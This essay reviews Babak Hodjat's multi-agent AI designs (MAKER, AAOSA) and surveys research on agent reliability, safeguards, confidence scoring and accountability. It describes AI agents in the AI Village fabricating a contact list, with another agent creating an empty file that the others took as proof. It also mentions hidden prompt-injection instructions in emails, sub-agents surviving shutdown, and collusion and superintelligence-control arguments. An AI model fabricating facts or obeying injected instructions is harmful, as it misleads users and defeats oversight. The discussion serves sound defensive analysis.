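In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Two rows of n coloured pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers again supplied the strategy and gave each model call a single move. Most moves caused almost no errors, but with 12 pieces a side, OpenAI's o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Even with voting, one-step agents failed on puzzles with more than 11 pieces a side, which take at least 168 moves. The same method, used in MAKER, had completed over a million moves of Towers of Hanoi.

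This is the most important test of MAKER so far, though it isn't an exact replication, because Pushkin and Abbé used the voting rule but did not discard suspicious replies. Discarding them might have helped, but a model that is confidently wrong can easily give a short, tidy reply. The number of steps in a task is therefore a poor guide to whether MAKER can handle it. The difficulty of the hardest step matters more, and a company may not know which step that is until the system fails there.

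In Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, the model first gives several single-move answers. If they disagree, it works out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, and the votes come from these longer attempts. A bad move often leads to a visible contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With LEAD, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 pieces a side. The agents did better because they saw more of the problem, which is a reason not to make every agent as narrow as possible. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, sometimes did better when it could choose how many moves to complete before starting afresh than when it had to stop after each move.

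Different models struggled with largely different moves, so a vote among several models might remove errors that a vote among repeated answers from one model cannot. Meyerson and colleagues also recommend more variety among agents, which neuro-san would allow. But neither team tested a vote among different models on these puzzles.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) offers some theoretical support for MAKER by showing mathematically that splitting a task and checking the parts can reduce errors almost to zero. However, its basic model deals with missing answers and does not cover agents that are persuasive but wrong. Voting failed in Checkers Jumping because agents confidently made the same mistakes.

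### When teams help and when they get in the way

Most multi-agent systems look less like MAKER and more like an office, with agents that have different roles and send each other messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared four kinds of team with a single agent in 260 configurations. They gave every design the same tools and prompts and a similar computing budget. The results varied enormously by task:

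| Task | Change in success compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents, since one can read regulatory filings while another searches the news. With a coordinating agent, the success rate rose from 35% to 63%. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, put the blocks in place and craft it. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages.

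The choice of design made little difference on the office tasks, which are the closest to what Cognizant sells. Kim and colleagues also found that teams did worse on tasks with many tools, because each agent had too little of the budget left to use them properly. This is in tension with Hodjat's expectation that a single agent will struggle as its job becomes more varied. Extra agents also tended to make results worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, better models will leave fewer tasks where a team is worth having.

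The study does not test Hodjat's designs directly. None of the teams used AAOSA. In the team whose agents worked separately, the system joined their answers without a vote, so that team's poor results are not evidence against MAKER. A company might also pay for more computing than the study's fixed budget allowed. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old. Still, the study is the best evidence here on ordinary agent teams, and it supports using them for work that splits into separate parts, rather than as a general rule.

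In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,000 records of such teams at work in seven popular frameworks. They identified 14 kinds of failure, which fall into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of results. The systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. These rates come from older models, such as GPT-4o, and are probably too high for current ones, but a better model alone does not fix a badly designed team. Adding an agent to verify the work helped but did not solve the problem.

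*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in forecasting. In one case, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. In another, the later agents in a chain produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. MAKER avoids the first problem because its voters never see each other's answers.

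An AAOSA network is more exposed to the failures that *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes among agents that keep private information. In one of these failures, an agent has the right ability but the others never discover it. If the payroll agent wrongly replies that a request is outside its area, the agents above it may never learn that it could have helped.

Large teams can also be wasteful. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building applications used the fewest tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) per agent with about eight agents. In larger teams, coordination used more tokens than it saved. Cognizant's intranet can still reasonably have more than 250 agents, since a question about leave should involve only a handful of them, but a large number of agents isn't an achievement in itself.

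### How far a single agent can go

Meyerson and colleagues motivate MAKER with the claim that a single model inevitably goes wrong within a few hundred steps of Towers of Hanoi. Cognizant cites experiments in which leading reasoning models of the time failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that failures in a variant of the puzzle were consistent with small random errors accumulating rather than a collapse of reasoning. That supports the claim behind MAKER, at least for a model that has to write out every move without tools.

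A model without tools isn't an agent by Hodjat's own definition, though. An agent can test its work as it goes, so one mistake doesn't have to ruin the whole job. It could write a program to solve Towers of Hanoi. Pushkin and Abbé cite a report that the same models that fail to list the moves can write this code.

Agents with tools can complete increasingly long tasks. The research organisation METR measures this by a model's time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, such as 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are improving rapidly in skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's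 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original chart. Longer tasks can easily involve more than a few hundred dependent steps, so the limit in the puzzle experiments may not hold for agents with tools.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the growth rate of the horizons hardly changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

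It is less clear how well these results carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. According to Newsroom America, models also remain weaker where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful. MAKER does not obviously solve this problem, because voting works best when there is one right answer and most replies give it.

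A 50% success rate would also be useless for payroll. Hodjat is right that such work needs far more reliability than a single attempt by a model provides, but splitting the work among many agents is only one way to get that reliability. A single agent could prepare the whole payroll, and ordinary software could check every total before anyone is paid.

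## Risks of AI agents, safeguards and responsibility

Much of an agent's work can't be checked by ordinary software the way a payroll total can. In *How to ensure the safety of modern AI agents and multi-agent systems*, a January 2025 article for the World Economic Forum, Hodjat warns that LLMs are opaque, make things up and misunderstand people. In VentureBeat's *Getting started with AI agents part 2*, he writes that agents can get stuck in endless exchanges. He told HFS that people come to trust agents too much because the agents are usually right.

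### What can go wrong

Opacity matters most after a mistake. If a payroll agent cuts an employee's leave pay, its builders can read every message it received, but they can't point to a line of code as the cause. They can ask the agent for its reasons, but these may not help much. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that the reasoning an LLM writes down does not always match the strategy it acts on.

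Invented facts can spread from one agent to the next. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

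Misunderstandings can also go unnoticed. In another of the report's examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary, but the booking agent treats the contractor as an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Hodjat told Dropbox that people misunderstand each other all the time, so machines that use human language will do it too.

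Hodjat calls an endless exchange between agents a "tailspin". An HR agent might ask the payroll agent for some dates, get a request for the same dates in return, and ask again. He thinks this happens more often when one agent has too many instructions, and recommends splitting its job among several agents.

Trusting agents too much makes all these mistakes harder to catch. A manager who has read 200 correct contract summaries may stop opening the contracts and miss a penalty clause that the next summary leaves out.

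### Following a risky payment

Hodjat advises builders to go through their agents one by one and decide which safeguards each needs, because putting every safeguard on every agent would be slow and expensive. An agent that pays suppliers would need most of the safeguards.

Suppose a fraudster posing as a company's stationery supplier emails the company's agents and asks for £48,000 to be paid that day into a new bank account. The real supplier usually bills about £4,000 a month.

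Hodjat would have had the company run the agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system that makes no real payments, long before this email arrived. He suggests testing small groups of agents first and having an LLM invent awkward cases. A false change of bank details would be one such case. But agents that behave well separately may not do so together, and Reid and colleagues warn of a wide gap between today's simplified tests and real use. A sandbox also has no real fraudster who changes tactics after a refusal.

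Hodjat advises against a coordinator that calls all the other agents, because the whole system then depends on it. He prefers a pipeline, in which one agent might read an invoice, the next match it to an order and the last prepare the payment. Each step is easy to follow, but early mistakes carry over into later steps. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

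They recommend that agents pass each other forms with fixed fields. An empty order-number field would stop the fraudulent invoice, whereas the missing number might go unnoticed in a fluent paragraph. This recommendation is in tension with Hodjat's enthusiasm for plain language as a universal protocol between agents, but a network can use both, and neuro-san can already carry named values outside the chat.

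The next safeguard is human approval. In VentureBeat, Hodjat suggests telling a purchasing agent that a person must confirm every purchase. The agent should call a function named check_with_human and "not proceed until it returns a value". But "no" is also a value, so an agent following that instruction literally could make a purchase the person had rejected. For critical work, Hodjat recommends enforcing such rules with ordinary code outside the agent. The code can block the payment tool until an approval is recorded, so the rule doesn't depend on how the model interprets a prompt.

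Even when written in code, a fixed rule covers only the cases its author thought of. If the company requires approval for payments above £10,000, the fraudster can avoid this by sending five invoices for £9,600 each.

A trust threshold can catch cases that nobody wrote a rule for. When an agent's confidence falls below a set level, the request goes to a person or to a simple fallback, such as paying only accounts already on file. But this email is clear, so the agent can be certain that it has copied the account number correctly and still send the money to a thief.

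Hodjat would also pair the payment agent with a safeguard agent that checks for risky, unethical or non-compliant behaviour, and hold the payment until that agent approves it. If both agents run on the same model and read the same email, they may make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The email may also contain hidden instructions for any AI that reads it. Researchers counted 506 such attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents.

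Using a different model for the safeguard agent should help, but the AI Village had a mix of models and the invented list still spread. It would help more to give the safeguard agent information that the payment agent lacks, such as the bank details in the signed contract. But a few lines of ordinary code could then compare the two account numbers more reliably than an agent could.

If the agents start asking each other about the missing order, a timeout can end the exchange. Hodjat suggests checking whether the history has grown too long or repetitive and, if so, stopping and starting over. Restarting is safe only if the agents' work has had no outside effects yet. If the payment went out before the timeout, a second attempt could pay the fraudster twice.

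Hodjat wants an emergency button that stops every agent, with ordinary software ready to take over critical work. Reid and colleagues warn that when a supervising agent stops, the agents it started may keep running, so the shutdown has to reach them too.

The safest option on Hodjat's list is to give the payment agent no payment tool at first. The agent only writes a work order, which a person carries out.

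### Measuring confidence

A trust threshold needs a number. In VentureBeat, Hodjat mentions a technique from his laboratory for measuring an LLM's uncertainty. He does not name it, but he probably means semantic density, which two of his colleagues developed. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, start from the idea that an answer is more trustworthy if the model's other likely answers mean the same thing. Their method works as follows:

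1. The model produces several other answers to the same question, and the program records the probability of each.
2. A smaller language model compares each of these with the answer under review. It estimates the probability that the two contradict each other (c) and the probability that they are unrelated (n).
3. Each comparison gets an agreement score of 1 − c − n/2. The score is 1 for answers with the same meaning, ½ for unrelated answers and 0 for contradictory ones.
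4. The semantic density is the average agreement score, in which likelier answers count for more:

SD = Σ pᵢ(1 − cᵢ − nᵢ/2) / Σ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i, adjusted for its length. Suppose an agent answers that a contract allows 30 days for payment, and that three other answers have adjusted probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first also gives 30 days, the second is irrelevant and the third gives 60 days. If the smaller model is certain about each comparison, the semantic density is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × ½ + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. With a threshold of 0.8, the question would go to a person.

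Qiu and Miikkulainen tested semantic density on seven open models and four sets of questions. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. The table shows averages across the seven models for semantic density and three of the six methods they compared it with. Degree measures how much the answers agree, without using their probabilities. Semantic entropy gives each question a single score instead of scoring each answer. The last method has the model judge whether its own answer is true.

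| Questions | Semantic density | Degree | Semantic entropy | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (CoQA) | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Science (SciQ) | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Web searches (Natural Questions) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Semantic density came first in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, and four comparison answers were usually enough. This is a good result for a method that needs no extra training. But a score of 0.78 means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one looks more trustworthy about 22% of the time. The method also needs the probabilities of the model's words, which some companies do not reveal. Most of the test answers were about a sentence long, and the main experiments did not cover actions such as payments.

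Semantic density is more fundamentally limited because it measures how consistent a model's answers are. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the score will be high, just as repeated errors can win MAKER's votes. For example, ten answers that all name the fraudster's account would score almost perfectly. Generating the extra answers also takes time and money, so Hodjat would measure uncertainty only for the more critical agents.

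### Approval by habit

Most of these safeguards rely on a human reviewer. A request goes to the reviewer when it triggers a rule, gets a low confidence score or draws an objection from a safeguard agent, and the reviewer then has to notice what is wrong with it.

If she gets 400 requests a day and one in 2,000 is fraudulent, she has little more than a minute for each and sees a fraud about once a week. According to Reid and colleagues, people in her position tend to over-trust the automated output, tire of repeated requests and approve them by reflex. Over time they may lose the skills they need to spot a mistake. This is the false sense of security that Hodjat described to HFS, and it weakens the safeguard he relies on most. Better agents could make this problem worse, because a reviewer who almost never finds an error has less reason to look for one.

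Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's load and slowing the agents down when requests exceed that limit. Companies can also add known errors to the review queue and count how many of them the reviewers catch, and have people make some decisions themselves so that they stay in practice. Low-risk actions that are easy to reverse may not need a reviewer.

Hodjat's trust thresholds help with this sorting only to the extent that the confidence scores are reliable. A high threshold lets fewer bad requests bypass the reviewer but sends her too many good ones. I would trust her approval more if the company could show how many planted errors she had caught.

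### Would tiny steps make AI safer?

Meyerson and colleagues, including Hodjat, argue that if important real-world tasks can be divided into tiny steps, each agent will see and affect so little that people can isolate, audit and control it more easily. They also argue that agents working on a step independently will have less chance to collude, and that using small models for most of the work avoids harmful behaviour that can arise in more powerful ones. Together, they write, these effects "could help mitigate the risk of uncontrollable superintelligence". They add that small models with narrow tasks may be less likely to become sentient by accident, and so to suffer.

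The experiments measured errors in puzzles and multiplication. They did not test whether people could audit the agents or whether the agents could collude, so these claims are arguments rather than experimental results.

Auditing is easy in Towers of Hanoi because a program can check every move. A person would find it much harder, since the million-move run produced at least three million replies, and reading one a second without a break would take 36 days. In a business process, the result can also be harmful even when every step looks fine. Reid and colleagues describe failures of this kind, in which no step is decisive and the harm comes from many individually reasonable actions. An agent that only formats bank details cannot detect that the payee is a fraudster. Its narrow view limits the damage it can do but also prevents it from seeing the purpose of the work, so someone still has to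 review the whole process.

The argument about collusion is stronger. MAKER's voting agents never receive one another's answers, so they cannot coordinate on a step. They can still make the same bad choice because they all run on one model.

Dividing a company's work among separate agents, even a thousand tiny ones, doesn't prevent collusion between companies either. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. These algorithms were not LLMs and couldn't communicate directly, but programs can learn to avoid price competition just by observing each other's prices.

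The claim about superintelligence holds if the danger comes from a single very capable model, because using many weak ones avoids it. But Meyerson and colleagues also want their systems to provide the benefits of superintelligence, and a system that powerful might be hard to control even if each part is simple. Reid and colleagues say one risk of multi-agent systems is that a group of agents can have abilities that no single member has.

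People supplied the plan in Towers of Hanoi, but a system that planned its own work would need agents that could see the whole task, and those agents would need the closest supervision. A wider view may also make agents more reliable, since Pushkin and Abbé found that agents handled difficult moves better when they saw more of the puzzle.

Dividing work into tiny steps is a sensible way to limit what one agent can do. It is much less convincing as protection against superintelligence, partly because it does not stop other developers from building larger models.

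### Agents from different companies

Reid and colleagues build their report around three situations. In the first, a company runs all the agents itself and can change or stop any of them. In the second, its agents deal with a supplier's agents, and it can't do the same to those, even if both companies accept common rules. The third is the open internet, where there may be no common rules. In the payment example, the company can cancel a transfer while the money is still in its own system. Once the money reaches another organisation, the company needs that organisation's cooperation or a legal process to get it back.

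Hodjat's main proposal here is technical standards, and he expects some to emerge that let companies plug other firms' agents into their networks. He recommended two existing standards to HFS, A2A for messages between agents and MCP for connecting agents to tools and data. Such standards save a lot of custom programming, but companies that share a format may still use the same word differently. In one company, "authorised" might mean that a manager has approved a payment, and in another only that the agent has permission to request it. Reid and colleagues therefore want companies to agree on definitions, test their agents together and settle in advance how to resolve disputes.

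There is still little experience with networks of AI agents. Reid and colleagues consulted people in industry in mid-2026 and had not yet seen organisations deliberately connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Cognizant may be ahead of most companies, since it reports a large network on its own intranet, but few outsiders have had the chance to learn how such networks fail.

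### Who answers for the result?

Hodjat writes that humans will remain "the sole bearers of responsibility" for the foreseeable future, unless culture and society change dramatically. He concludes that people should have the final say over agents' riskier actions.

Hodjat does not want people to supervise everything, though. He told Dropbox that "co-pilot" is a good term for reassuring people that AI will always work beside them, but that AI won't always do so. People already delegate many tasks to technology, and he sees no reason to treat every use of AI differently. The two views are consistent if approval depends on risk. For example, an agent could reorder printer paper by itself, but a person would approve a payment to a new account.

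However, Hodjat's conclusion does not quite follow from his premise. People can be responsible for decisions they did not individually approve, as employers often are for their staff's work. A company that is responsible for its agents has a reason to limit, test and monitor them. Approving each action is one way to do this, but it may not be the best way if the reviewer is tired.

It is also unclear which humans he holds responsible. On the podcast, he listed "Who is responsible when they screw up?" among the questions people still need to answer. If the fraudulent payment goes through, responsibility could fall on the reviewer who approved it, the manager who gave her 400 requests a day, the team that set the threshold or the firm that supplied the agent.

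Reid and colleagues want every agent to have its own identity and a named owner, and reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent as well as approve its requests. These measures would suit Hodjat's advice to HFS that teams should build their own agents and connect them to a shared, governed network, because it is easy to lose track of who owns which agent when many teams are building them.

Hodjat is optimistic about testing and supervising agents because companies have long done the same with human workers. The comparison is useful up to a point, since companies can give agents as few permissions as possible, keep records, and make sure that no agent both requests and approves a payment. But a thousand copies of an agent can share one flaw and act on it before anyone can step in, and the threat of dismissal will not make them more careful.

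In both articles, Hodjat treats governance mainly as a job for the companies that use agents. He says safeguards can reduce legal exposure, but he does not propose laws or discuss catastrophic risk. The MAKER paper has nine authors, so its passage on superintelligence is not good evidence of how likely he personally thinks such a catastrophe is.
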